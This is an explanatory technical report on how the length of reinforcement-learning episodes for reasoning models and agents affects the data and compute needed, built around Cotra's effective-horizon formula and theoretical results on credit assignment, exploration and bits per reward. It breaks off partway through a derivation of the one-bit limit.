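# Episode length and data cost in reinforcement learning for reasoning models and agents since 2024

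## What the effective-horizon concept predicts

A large language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Large models have billions or more of them. The computation used in training is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. Since late 2024, developers have put more and more of that computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It attempts a task, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The attempts have also become long. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens of working before answering a mathematics problem. An agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line, may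 take dozens of steps before anyone can check whether it succeeded.

Cotra (2020) predicted how the data needed for training would grow with episode length before the reasoning models and agents in this report existed. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The estimate depended heavily on the assumption that the data needed to train a model grows in proportion to the length of the feedback loop from which the model learns.

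### From next-token prediction to reinforcement learning

Language models are first pretrained on existing text. At each position in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is larger when the model gave the actual next token a lower probability, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce that penalty. Because the text already contains the correct next token at each position, a passage of 1,000 tokens yields about 1,000 corrections.

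Reinforcement learning usually starts from a pretrained model. The trainer supplies a prompt, such as a competition problem whose answer is a whole number. The model then generates an episode, or rollout, which is one complete attempt from the prompt to the final answer. It picks each token with some randomness, so two episodes for the same prompt will differ. A program compares the final answer with the known one and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Researchers call this a verifiable reward because an automatic check produces it. For code, the check can be a set of unit tests, which Cotra listed in 2020 among the signals that could train code-writing models.

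A single reward is hard to interpret, since a reward of 1 means little on a problem the model always solves. Many developers therefore draw a group of episodes for each prompt and compare each reward with the group's average, as in the algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). If the model makes eight attempts and two succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. (GRPO usually also divides these differences by the spread of the rewards, which changes their size but not their signs.) A policy-gradient step then makes the tokens of the two successful episodes more probable and those of the six failures less probable, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

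In the plain version of this method, every token in an episode gets the same credit. A 10,000-token solution may contain one decisive idea and pages of routine algebra, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Working out which actions earned the reward is called the credit assignment problem. It is one of the main reasons to suspect that long episodes provide little learning per token. A model gets about 10,000 corrections from 10,000 tokens of pretraining text, but only a single number from an episode of the same length.

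### Cotra's formula

Cotra calls the length of the feedback loop the effective horizon length, H. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes the full definition: H is the average amount of data a model must process before one can tell, with a given confidence, whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Sparse rewards, noisy rewards, actions with delayed consequences, luck in the outcome, and rare situations that matter a great deal can all lengthen H. It is therefore a different quantity from task duration. If rewards are very noisy, it may take several episodes to tell a good change from a bad one, and H then exceeds the length of an episode. Informative feedback halfway through an episode can make H shorter than the episode.

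Cotra measured H in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second, and an explainer by the research institute Epoch AI gives her example: people read about three or four words a second, so for a language model a subjective second is however long it takes to process three or four words. The full formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

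where

- F is the computation that the model performs per subjective second, in FLOP;
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point;
- P is the number of parameters;
- K and α are constants that turn the number of parameters into a number of data points, K × P^α. Her worked example uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

F × H is the compute needed for one data point, and K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs. Total training compute is the product of the two, so doubling H doubles the total.

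Cotra assumed this proportionality rather than deriving it. An artificial example makes it plausible. If every frame of an Atari game were followed by a blank one, an agent would have to process twice as much data to learn the same things. In real tasks, however, extra steps usually involve extra decisions, which can make learning harder or can resemble decisions the model has already mastered.

She called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought it could plausibly be anywhere from one subjective second to several subjective years. She divided that range into three bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale and, for each band, gave a median estimate of the computation a transformative model would require.

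| Band | Range of H (subjective time) | Median H | Median training requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) | about 32 seconds | about 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 million seconds (about 1.7 weeks) | about 8.8 hours | about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long | 1 million to 1 billion seconds (about 32 years) | about 1 year | about 10³⁸ FLOP |

For a fixed model size, the choice of horizon alone changes the requirement by six or seven orders of magnitude between the short and long bands. From one band to the next, the median horizon grows a thousandfold and the median requirement about three-thousandfold. The difference between those two factors deserves little weight, because the distributions are subjective, their medians are rounded, and Epoch AI's figures for the same bands (10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷) grow only about three hundredfold with each successive band.

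Cotra worked one example through in numbers: a model that learns to play an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. This is meta-learning, in which the skill to be acquired is learning itself. A trainer can judge such a model only after it has had time to get good at a new game, so she set H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. For the model she assumed a size between the brain of a bee and that of a mouse, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The calculation then runs:

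- data points needed: 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰
- price of each: 3,600 × 10¹¹ = 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP
- total: about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Cotra rounds this to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and, at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, gets $200 million. (Her printed calculation uses 10¹¹ as the parameter count, which would give 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about sixteen times too much. Her total requires 3 × 10⁹ parameters.) She thought the price made it unsurprising that nobody had built such a model.

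The 65 billion one-hour data points in this example amount to more than 7 million years of play. By comparison, Cotra estimates that OpenAI's Dota-playing system trained on 7,000 subjective years of its game and DeepMind's StarCraft system AlphaStar on 400,000. The estimated training cost also depends on the assumed horizon of one hour. If one subjective minute were enough to tell a better learner from a worse one, the same formula would give 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $4 million.

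### Tasks that mix short and long horizons

Almost any useful skill draws on abilities with different horizons. A StarCraft player needs reflexes at every moment, tactics several times a game, and a strategy that can be judged only when the game ends. A novelist needs grammar in each sentence and a consistent plot across hundreds of pages. The formula takes a single H, so using it requires choosing how to average these horizons. Cotra described three ways of thinking about that choice.

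On one view, most training can be short-horizon. Pretraining gives dense feedback and builds concepts that many later skills can share, so a model needs very little extra training on long tasks, and H for the whole problem stays close to that of next-token prediction. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of essay writing. A model could make a million attempts at writing a good next sentence and then produce a whole essay by repeating that skill, without ever training on complete essays. This view depends on whether the hardest and most valuable tasks also break down into short pieces.

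The opposite view is that long-horizon training dominates. On this view, some fraction p of the data, perhaps 1% or 10%, must come from long-horizon behaviour, especially learning complicated new skills over months or years. H is then at least p times the long horizon, so it stays large even when p is small. For example, 1% of a subjective year is more than three and a half days, well inside the medium band. Cotra based the case for a long horizon on evolution. Natural selection, acting over generations that each lasted months or years, seems to have shaped the human ability to learn quickly, so it might take comparably long to see which of two models learns better.

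On an intermediate view, the amount of data decays exponentially as the timescale grows. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what remains to the next, and so on up to a billion seconds. The effective horizon is about 4.4 subjective years with q = 0.2 but 15 subjective minutes with q = 0.8. If each timescale is ten times the one before, then at q = 0.8 each gets a fifth as much data as the one before but still contributes twice as much to the average. At q = 0.9 every timescale contributes equally, and the average falls to about nine seconds. A modest difference in how well short-horizon skills transfer to longer tasks could therefore determine whether long horizons require a prohibitive amount of compute or almost no extra.

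Cotra also gave a toy version of the average. Imagine a simulated body with many joints, in a world where the only reward comes from moving left for 10,000 timesteps. Learning to move at all is complicated, but it has a horizon of about one step. Learning which way to go has a horizon of 10,000 steps and is trivially simple. If the model needs N data points for the movement and M for the direction, the effective horizon is roughly

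(N × 1 + M × 10⁴) / (N + M)

With a million data points for movement and a hundred for direction, this comes to about 2. She was unsure how well the toy case represents real training, since it is hard to tell what share of a network's capacity goes to any one sub-skill. But she thought OpenAI's Dota system fit the pattern. It had a horizon of about two minutes in a game that, by her figure, lasts about twenty minutes, yet it beat strong human players because its excellent close combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

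Cotra gave six reasons why H might be short. Human ratings or demonstrations can stand in for distant outcomes, and models can chain short steps of reasoning. Skills from short problems may carry over to long ones, and long-range behaviour may be simple enough to learn from few examples. Some valuable work has a natural horizon of hours or days, and an agent may act only at the start of a task whose consequences then unfold without it. When she began, Cotra leaned towards the view that long-horizon training dominates, but she ended very uncertain.

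The later essay *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, suggests dividing training into phases and applying the formula to each separately. The horizon would be one token for pretraining and longer for the reinforcement learning that follows. The author had not tested this, and tentatively concluded that the hypothesis is too hard to use for numerical forecasts, because horizons are difficult to measure and transfer from easier tasks can save so much data. For direct training without such transfer, the essay says the theoretical evidence weakly favours the hypothesis and the empirical evidence is inconclusive.

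### What a tenfold longer episode should cost

For the reinforcement-learning phase, the cost splits into three factors that developers can in principle count:

training FLOP = episodes × tokens per episode × FLOP per token

The last factor depends mainly on model size, though it rises slowly as the context grows. If one episode counts as one data point, the other two factors correspond to Cotra's terms, with tokens per episode as H and the number of episodes as K × P^α.

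A training run of one million episodes at 1,000 tokens each uses a billion tokens. There are three competing predictions for what happens if the tasks become ten times as long but the model and the target pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) stay the same.

If the number of episodes stays at one million, the run consumes ten billion tokens and costs ten times as much. Cotra's formula, applied literally, gives this result because its number of data points depends on model size, not on H.

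If longer episodes are also less informative, training needs more of them. If the number of episodes also rose tenfold, the run would use 100 billion tokens, a hundred times as many as before. The argument for needing more episodes rests on credit assignment. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2026 study of language-model agents, says that with more steps, it gets harder to work out which earlier decisions led to success or failure. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* points out that policy-gradient estimates become noisier as the horizon lengthens, and that averaging out the noise takes proportionally more samples. The essay uses this to support the proportional rule, but if a sample means a whole episode, training needs more episodes as well as more tokens in each, so data requirements grow faster than the rule predicts.

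The remaining possibility is that a few long episodes are enough. We would expect this if short-horizon training dominates. Adding ten thousand episodes of 10,000 tokens each to the million short ones would raise the total by 10%, from 1 billion tokens to 1.1 billion. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* also gives this possibility some support, since agents trained on shorter tasks often handled longer ones without further training. The two findings are compatible, because direct training on long episodes can be inefficient even if little of it is needed.

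Intermediate outcomes are also possible. For example, Hilton and co-authors found an affine relation in controlled experiments, where the data needed is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. When the fixed amount is large, the total looks flat at short horizons and becomes roughly proportional to the horizon only at long ones.

Two things complicate any test of these predictions. First, Cotra's formula estimates the training needed for a network that starts from scratch, whereas reinforcement learning on a language model starts with most of the model's abilities already learned in pretraining. If a real run needed far fewer episodes than K × P^α, her constants would not fit this phase, but the amount of training needed could still be proportional to episode length. Second, a reasoning model partly determines the length of its own episodes, so they can get longer without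 any change in the task. For example, it can learn to write 10,000 tokens on a problem that it used to answer in 1,000.

### Tokens, turns and working hours

"Length" has at least three meanings in this literature: the number of tokens generated, the number of turns, and the time a person would need to do the task. A turn is one cycle in which an agent acts and receives a result. An episode can be long by one measure and short by another. A model might generate 30,000 tokens in a single turn on a hard mathematics problem. Booking a trip on a website might take 40 turns and only 4,000 generated tokens, with far more text for the model to read, and might take a person ten minutes. Which of the two tasks would take a person longer depends on who does the mathematics.

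Episode length can be measured in tokens, turns or human working time. The number of tokens determines how much computation an episode uses. The number of turns is closer to the number of separate decisions among which a reward must be divided, although a long chain of thought also contains many decisions within one turn. Human working time gives some indication of a task's difficulty, but very little indication of how much text a model will produce to complete it.

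Tokens are the closest measure to Cotra's subjective seconds. At three or four words a second, a subjective hour is roughly 14,000 to 19,000 tokens, and the boundary between her short and medium bands is about 4,000 to 5,000 tokens. The 30,000-token mathematics episode therefore lasts about two subjective hours. If H equals episode length, the episode belongs in the medium band, whether a person would need ten minutes or a week to solve the problem.

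The effective horizon is most likely to be confused with the "time horizon" of METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It describes what a finished model can do, and models usually work much faster than skilled people. METR notes that even estimating a research speed-up from a time horizon is difficult, because it requires data on how long people spend prompting the model, waiting for it and checking its output. AI Futures Project uses Cotra's concept to explain why models struggle with long tasks, and adds in a footnote that her definition differs from its own.

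Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast, treats task length and effective horizon as one scale. It concludes that the "seconds" version of her estimate is ruled out because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are moving through tasks that take hours. This doesn't follow, because her short band concerns the amount of experience per data point during training. A model that could handle hour-long tasks after training mainly on short feedback loops would be evidence for a short effective horizon. Her forecast, which centred on the 2050s, was too late, but that doesn't count against long horizons either, since the retrospective attributes the error mainly to algorithmic progress, which ran at about 200% a year where the forecast had assumed about 30%.

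## Theory: credit assignment, exploration and the number of episodes

Training on longer episodes may require more of them, although Cotra's formula, applied literally, keeps the number the same. First, a single reward has to account for more actions in a longer episode, which makes each update noisier. Second, a long task may need so many correct steps in a row that the model almost never succeeds, leaving it with no successes to learn from. In simple theoretical models, noise increases the data needed in proportion to episode length or its square, while rare success can increase it exponentially.

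### Why one reward gives a noisy gradient

A policy-gradient step adds up the parameter changes that would make each action in an episode more likely, then multiplies the sum by the reward minus a baseline, such as the group's average reward. The result estimates the gradient, the direction in which the model's average reward rises fastest.

A toy example shows how the noise in this estimate depends on the number of actions. Suppose an episode consists of T choices between heads and tails, and the model initially picks each with equal probability. The reward depends on only one of these choices, and is 1 if the model picks heads there and 0 if it picks tails. The baseline is 0.5. Each choice has its own parameter, which is pushed by +0.5 for heads or −0.5 for tails, multiplied by the reward minus the baseline.

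- At the decisive choice, heads gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and tails gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. The push is always 0.25 towards heads, which is correct.
- At any other choice, the push is +0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability, because the reward has nothing to do with that choice. Its average is zero and its variance is 1/16.
- The variances of these T − 1 stray pushes add up to (T − 1)/16.
- Averaging over a batch of B episodes divides this variance by B, while the correct push stays at 0.25, or 1/16 when squared.

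The noise therefore equals the signal when B = T − 1, which means 9 episodes for 10 choices and 999 for 1,000. Averaging over c times as many episodes divides the variance by c, so if the variance is c times as large, the batch must also be c times as large to keep the same precision.

A language model uses the same parameters for every token, so a stray push on one token can change its behaviour on others. If the parameters were separate, stray pushes would do little harm, since they would only affect choices that don't matter. Making one token more likely makes the alternatives less likely, so the pushes on a token average to zero before the reward is taken into account, and the variances add up in much the same way as they would with separate parameters. Tokens that the model is almost certain to choose add very little variance, so T is closer to the number of real decisions than to the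 number of tokens.

When only one action affects the reward, making episodes ten times longer requires about ten times as many episodes and a hundred times as many tokens. Token use grows more slowly if every action contributes. Suppose all T choices in an episode depend on one shared parameter and the reward is the fraction of heads. The gradient estimate for that parameter has a mean of 0.25 for any T and a variance of (1 − 1/T)/8, which barely changes between T = 10 and T = 1,000. The number of episodes required therefore stays about the same, and the number of tokens grows only in proportion to T. Credit assignment alone can thus predict either linear or quadratic growth in tokens, depending on how many of the actions affect the reward.

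### The proposition of Hilton, Tang and Schulman

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, worked out the effect of the horizon for a case in which every step has its own reward. The trainer decides how far credit for a reward extends back in time by setting a discount rate γ. A reward that arrives k steps after an action counts towards that action with weight γ^k. They set

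γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

where h is the horizon in steps. At h = 1 the discount rate is zero, and each action gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 100 it is about 0.98, and each action also gets credit for many rewards that came later.

Their proposition concerns the covariance matrix of the gradient, which extends the idea of variance to many parameters at once:

gradient covariance ≈ Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

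Neither Σ nor Π depends on h. Σ is the noise inherent to the task, which would remain even with perfect credit assignment. Π is the noise from imperfect credit assignment. At h = 1 the bracket is zero, so only Σ remains.

The argument is short. If steps are independent, an action has no influence on any later reward, so all the later rewards credited to it are noise. The value network, which predicts future reward, learns to subtract their average but can't remove their random variation. The variance of that noise is the variance of one reward times

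γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = γ²/(1 − γ²)

Substituting for γ turns this into (h + 1/h − 2)/4. The constant ¼ and the variance of the reward go into Π.

Apart from the small 1/h term, the covariance is affine in h, so the relative effect of a longer horizon depends on the size of the constant part. For a single parameter with Σ = Π = 1, raising h from 10 to 100 increases the variance from 9.1 to about 99, almost elevenfold. With Σ = 1,000 and Π = 1, the same change increases it by only 9%, from about 1,008 to 1,098. Hilton and colleagues used the rule that a variance c times as large needs a batch c times as large to conclude that the number of samples needed to reach a given performance should also be affine in h. Their experiment with handwritten digits broadly agreed.

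A sample here is one step, not one episode. The proposition therefore supports Cotra's proportional rule at long horizons, with a fixed amount of data added, rather than the quadratic rule.

The assumption of independent steps is very strong, because it means each state is drawn at random, unaffected by the previous state or by anything the agent did. In a proof or a program, later steps build on earlier ones, so some of the later reward is due to the earlier action. A language model trained on final answers also gets one reward per episode, not one per step. The proposition has only a proof sketch with informal approximations, and Hilton and colleagues were unsure whether the fixed part is negligible in any realistic task. They speculated that the horizon, in a more general sense, depends on how long rewards are delayed relative to the actions the agent is currently learning. The horizon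 could then grow during training, as the agent moves from skills with quick feedback to skills with slower feedback.

### How rarely long tasks succeed

Independent steps also remove the need for exploration, the search for behaviour that earns any reward. Exploration is a problem when successes are rare, whereas noise makes it hard to interpret the successes that do occur.

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 99%, errors are independent, and any error makes the episode fail. The model then completes 100 steps with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and 1,000 steps with probability about 0.004%. The table extends this calculation to group sampling with 16 episodes per prompt.

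| Steps in the task | Episodes that succeed | Groups of 16 with at least one success | Average steps generated per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99.9% | about 270 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 55% | about 6,100 |
| 500 | 0.66% | 10% | about 76,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.07% | about 23 million |

At 100 steps, almost every group contains both successes and failures and so contributes to the update. At 1,000 steps, only about one group in 1,450 contains a success. The others contribute nothing, although each still takes 16,000 steps to generate. Making the task ten times as long therefore multiplies the number of steps needed per success by about 85,000. Larger groups don't help much, since a group would need about 16,000 episodes to have an even chance of containing a success.

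A better starting model removes the problem. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 1,000-step tasks 37% of the time, the same rate at which the weaker model completes 100-step tasks. For small error rates, the success rate depends on the number of steps multiplied by the chance of an error at each, so keeping the same success rate on a task ten times longer requires an error rate ten times lower. A developer could achieve this by training the weaker model on 100-step tasks until it makes an error only once in a thousand steps, and then moving on to 1,000-step tasks. This works only if the long tasks use the same kinds of steps. Real agents can also notice and repair some of their mistakes, so long tasks are less hopeless than the table suggests.

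Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved a related result for a simplified language model. Only its final layer is trainable, and each prompt has exactly one correct response, N tokens long. The reward is 1 if the whole response is correct and 0 otherwise. Let α be the probability that the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) gives the correct response. The number of rewards that training needs then grows roughly as

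1/α + 1/ε

where ε is the error rate that the trained model should reach. The full expression also has a factor for how clearly the correct token stands out from the others, and some logarithms. Length has almost no effect of its own once α is fixed. If the base model succeeds one time in 50, 1/α is 50 for a short response and for a long one. Length matters because α usually falls as responses get longer.

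If the base model does no better than guessing, α is k^−N, where k is the number of possible tokens at each position. Even with two options per position, a 100-token response would take around 10³⁰ attempts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also proved a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no algorithm using the same outcome rewards can avoid this. They looked for this pattern in Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, on 500 mathematics problems. Post-training raised the probability of correct responses except on the hardest fraction of problems, where the estimated probability was zero both before and after.

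The theorem is probably too pessimistic about ordinary reasoning tasks, because a mathematics problem has many acceptable derivations and a final-answer check accepts any of them. But it gives a useful condition for Cotra's rule. The number of episodes can stay roughly constant as tasks get longer only if the starting model's chance of success doesn't fall sharply.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) also use the term "effective horizon", but with a different meaning from Cotra's. Theirs is roughly the number of steps an agent must look ahead to find the best next action, if it estimates the outcome beyond that point by acting at random. A game of 1,000 moves can have an effective horizon of one if, at every turn, random play wins more often after a good move than after a bad one. In their analysis, the number of samples can grow exponentially with the effective horizon, whereas Cotra's cost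 estimate is only proportional to H, so the two quantities can't be substituted for each other.

### Bounds that hardly depend on the horizon

Some results in reinforcement-learning theory seem to contradict the idea that longer tasks need more episodes. Jiang and Agarwal (*Open Problem*, 2018) pointed out that the best guarantees then known depended on the horizon only superficially, although people regard long-horizon problems as very hard. They asked whether removing certain technical assumptions would reveal a real dependence, and conjectured that the number of episodes must grow in proportion to the horizon even when the total reward in an episode never exceeds 1.

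The conjecture turned out to be false. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, gave an efficient algorithm that comes within ε of the best possible average reward after roughly

SA/ε² + S²A/ε

episodes, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The horizon appears only in logarithmic factors. When ε is small, the first term dominates, and it matches the number needed for a problem that is just one step long.

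This is possible because the same rules apply at every step. An agent that spends 1,000 steps among 20 states visits each state 50 times on average, so longer episodes give it more information about what each action does. If the rules can change from step to step, that advantage disappears. Zhang and colleagues note that regret, the total reward lost while learning, then has to grow by a factor of √H, where H is now the number of steps in an episode. Reaching the same accuracy then takes about H times as many episodes.

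Even under the favourable result, the number of steps still grows in proportion to the horizon, as Cotra assumed, because the result counts episodes. The bound is also of very little use for language models, whose state is all the text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible states after ten tokens, so S is enormous and the model almost never returns to the same state. The algorithm keeps estimates for each state and adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, whereas GRPO does neither.

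A result on imitation learning is closer to how developers train language models. In imitation learning, a model copies an expert's actions instead of learning from rewards. Researchers have traditionally worried that one early mistake takes the learner into situations the expert never demonstrated, where it makes more mistakes. Under the older analysis, the number of demonstrations needed could grow with the square of the horizon.

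Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this growth is avoidable with the logarithmic loss, the same penalty that developers use in pretraining. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved with probability at least 1 − δ that

shortfall in reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the maximum total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from (this Π is unrelated to the matrix above), and n is the number of demonstrations. The horizon doesn't appear in the bound. With R = 1, a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01, whether each demonstration has 100 steps or 10,000.

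The guarantee requires that the total reward not grow with the horizon and that the expert's policy be among the candidates. It also requires the learner to use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, because log |Π| grows with the horizon if each step has its own parameters. If the expert acts randomly, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n, but still doesn't depend on the horizon when total reward is bounded. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that performance for a given number of demonstrations stayed the same or improved slightly as the horizon grew. The results for text generation with transformers were broadly similar but less clear.

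Imitation avoids credit assignment and exploration, the two problems that make reinforcement learning need so much data here. Every action has its own target, so there is no single reward to divide among the actions, and the demonstrations already contain successful behaviour, so the model doesn't have to find it by exploring. Someone still has to produce the demonstrations, and longer ones contain more tokens to train on.

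### Outcome and process supervision

Rewarding intermediate steps is another way around these problems. Researchers call this process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which rewards only the episode as a whole. A combination lock shows how much step rewards could help. A lock with four dials of ten digits can take up to 10,000 tries if it only opens when all four digits are right. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, 40 tries are enough.

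Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu found the same contrast in their simplified language model. If the trainer can check after each token whether the response is correct so far, the worst-case number of rewards falls from about k^N to about N × k, so it grows linearly with length instead of exponentially. This is because the base model only has to find the next correct token from a correct beginning, rather than produce the entire response by luck.

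Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They proved that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the horizon. Their method starts from a fixed set of episodes with only total rewards. It finds step-by-step rewards that add up to those totals as closely as possible, and then trains on the reconstructed rewards. The error this adds is roughly proportional to

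H^1.5 × √(C/n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of episodes, and C measures how well the data covers the situations that the new policy will reach.

The results are compatible because Jia and co-authors assume good coverage, meaning that the recorded episodes already include the states and actions a good policy would use, though not necessarily all in one episode. This assumption largely removes the need for exploration but not for credit assignment. In the worst case that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study, the learner has to find the correct response itself.

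The polynomial factors can also be very large. To keep the error fixed in the formula above, n has to grow as H³, so a guarantee for episodes ten times longer would need a thousand times as many of them. This is an upper bound, and the true requirement may be much lower. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reduces the gap between outcome and process supervision to a single factor of the horizon when learning from a fixed dataset. Making episodes ten times longer would still multiply the data requirement by ten, on top of any increase that process supervision would need.

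Step-by-step rewards don't have to come from human graders. Jia and colleagues also proved that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. An action's advantage is how much it changes the expected final reward, compared with the policy's average choice at that point. A trainer can estimate it by generating several continuations from the middle of an episode. If 30% of continuations started before a step succeed, and 60% of those started after it succeed, the step has an advantage of about 0.3. This method gets more information from each episode but uses more compute to generate the continuations.

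Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, warn that naive rewards for partial progress are often biased and lead to suboptimal policies. Their alternative rewards progress on segments of a task and avoids this bias, but it needs one reference solution per task, which a final-answer check does not. In theory and in synthetic environments, the method scaled exponentially better with task length than a single reward at the end. On extremely hard mathematics problems, training on final answers made no progress, while segment rewards raised the success rate when the model had a larger token budget at test time.

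## Theory: how much a model can learn from one reward

Another way to predict how much data long episodes require is to calculate how much information each one gives the model. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit, however many tokens the model wrote in the episode, so the maximum information per token falls as episodes get longer. If a skill takes a fixed number of bits to learn, the minimum number of training tokens rises in proportion to episode length, as in Cotra's formula.

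### Ord's comparison with pretraining

The philosopher Toby Ord published this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, September 2025). The essay starts with how much a model can learn from one token of pretraining text. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so the model can learn at most that much from a token. A model that already knows how common each token is can learn about 11 bits. Later, the model can predict most tokens fairly well from context, and Ord estimates that it can learn about 3 bits per token for most of training.

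For reinforcement learning, Ord used two examples:

- DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. Its May 2025 update used about 23,000. With episodes of more than 10,000 tokens, a pass-or-fail reward gives less than 0.0001 bits per token.
- METR allowed OpenAI's model o3 about 16 million tokens per task, counting both what it read and what it wrote. With that allowance, o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 1.5 hours. Ord guessed that about a million of the tokens were output. Training on such tasks would give less than one bit per million generated tokens.

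He concluded that reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of training compute than pretraining. The range is approximate. Dividing 3 bits per token by the rates in his two examples gives ratios of 30,000 and 3 million. A ratio of 1,000 corresponds to episodes of about 300 tokens.

Ord checked the 3-bit figure against the size of GPT-4. By his estimates, GPT-4 has 10¹² parameters, which take up about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and it trained on 10¹³ tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. But networks can't use all of their storage. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained a small language model to memorise random tokens and found that it stored about 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could retain only about 0.4 bits per training token. With this figure, Ord's ratios would fall to about 4,000 and 400,000,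 which are still very large.

### How the pass rate changes the information

An episode gives a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, included this in the calculation by splitting it into two factors:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

In reinforcement learning, a sample is one episode. Longer episodes reduce the first factor because each takes more computation. The second factor depends on the pass rate p, and its maximum is the entropy of the result, or how surprising the result is on average:

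h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits but happens in only 1 of 100 episodes on average, so successes contribute 0.066 bits per episode. A failure carries only 0.0145 bits and happens in the other 99, so failures contribute about 0.014. The total is 0.08 bits per episode. The table shows how many tokens a model must generate per bit.

| Pass rate | Most bits per episode | Tokens per bit, 10,000-token episodes | Tokens per bit, million-token episodes |
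|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 21,000 | 2.1 million |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 124,000 | 12.4 million |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.011 | 880,000 | 88 million |

A reward provides as little information when the pass rate is very high as when it is very low. Ord notes that this could be a problem for developers who want to make a model more than 99% reliable at a task it already does well.

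If longer tasks are also harder, each episode takes more steps and provides less information. In the earlier example of a model that gets each step right 99% of the time, going from 100 to 300 steps cuts the information per episode from 0.95 to 0.28 bits, so the information per step falls about tenfold.

Patel compared these figures with supervised learning, in which the trainer shows the model the right answer. This provides −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model had given that answer, or 6.6 bits if p is 1%. The right answer also shows whether the model's guess was correct, so on average it must be at least as informative as the reward. For example, if a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, seeing the right one provides 1.49 bits on average, while finding out whether a sampled guess was right provides 0.91. The formulas seem to favour reinforcement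 learning when p is above 50%, but only because the supervised formula measures the surprise of a particular answer and the reinforcement learning formula averages over outcomes.

Patel also argued that models would spend most of their training at uninformative pass rates, because each tenfold improvement in the pass rate should take about the same amount of compute. He based this on scaling laws for pretraining, which describe prediction error and so may not apply to pass rates in reinforcement learning. Developers can also avoid uninformative pass rates by choosing problems that the current model solves about half the time.

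### The proof of the one-bit limit

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives a more formal version of the limit. The policy-gradient update from one episode is

G = S × A

where S is the parameter change that would make the episode's tokens more likely, and A is the advantage, the reward minus a baseline. The trainer can compute S from the model's output without knowing the reward. Anything the update reveals about which behaviour the task rewards must therefore come from A. If R is the unknown reward function and A can take B different values, then

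information in G about R ≤ entropy of A ≤ log₂ B

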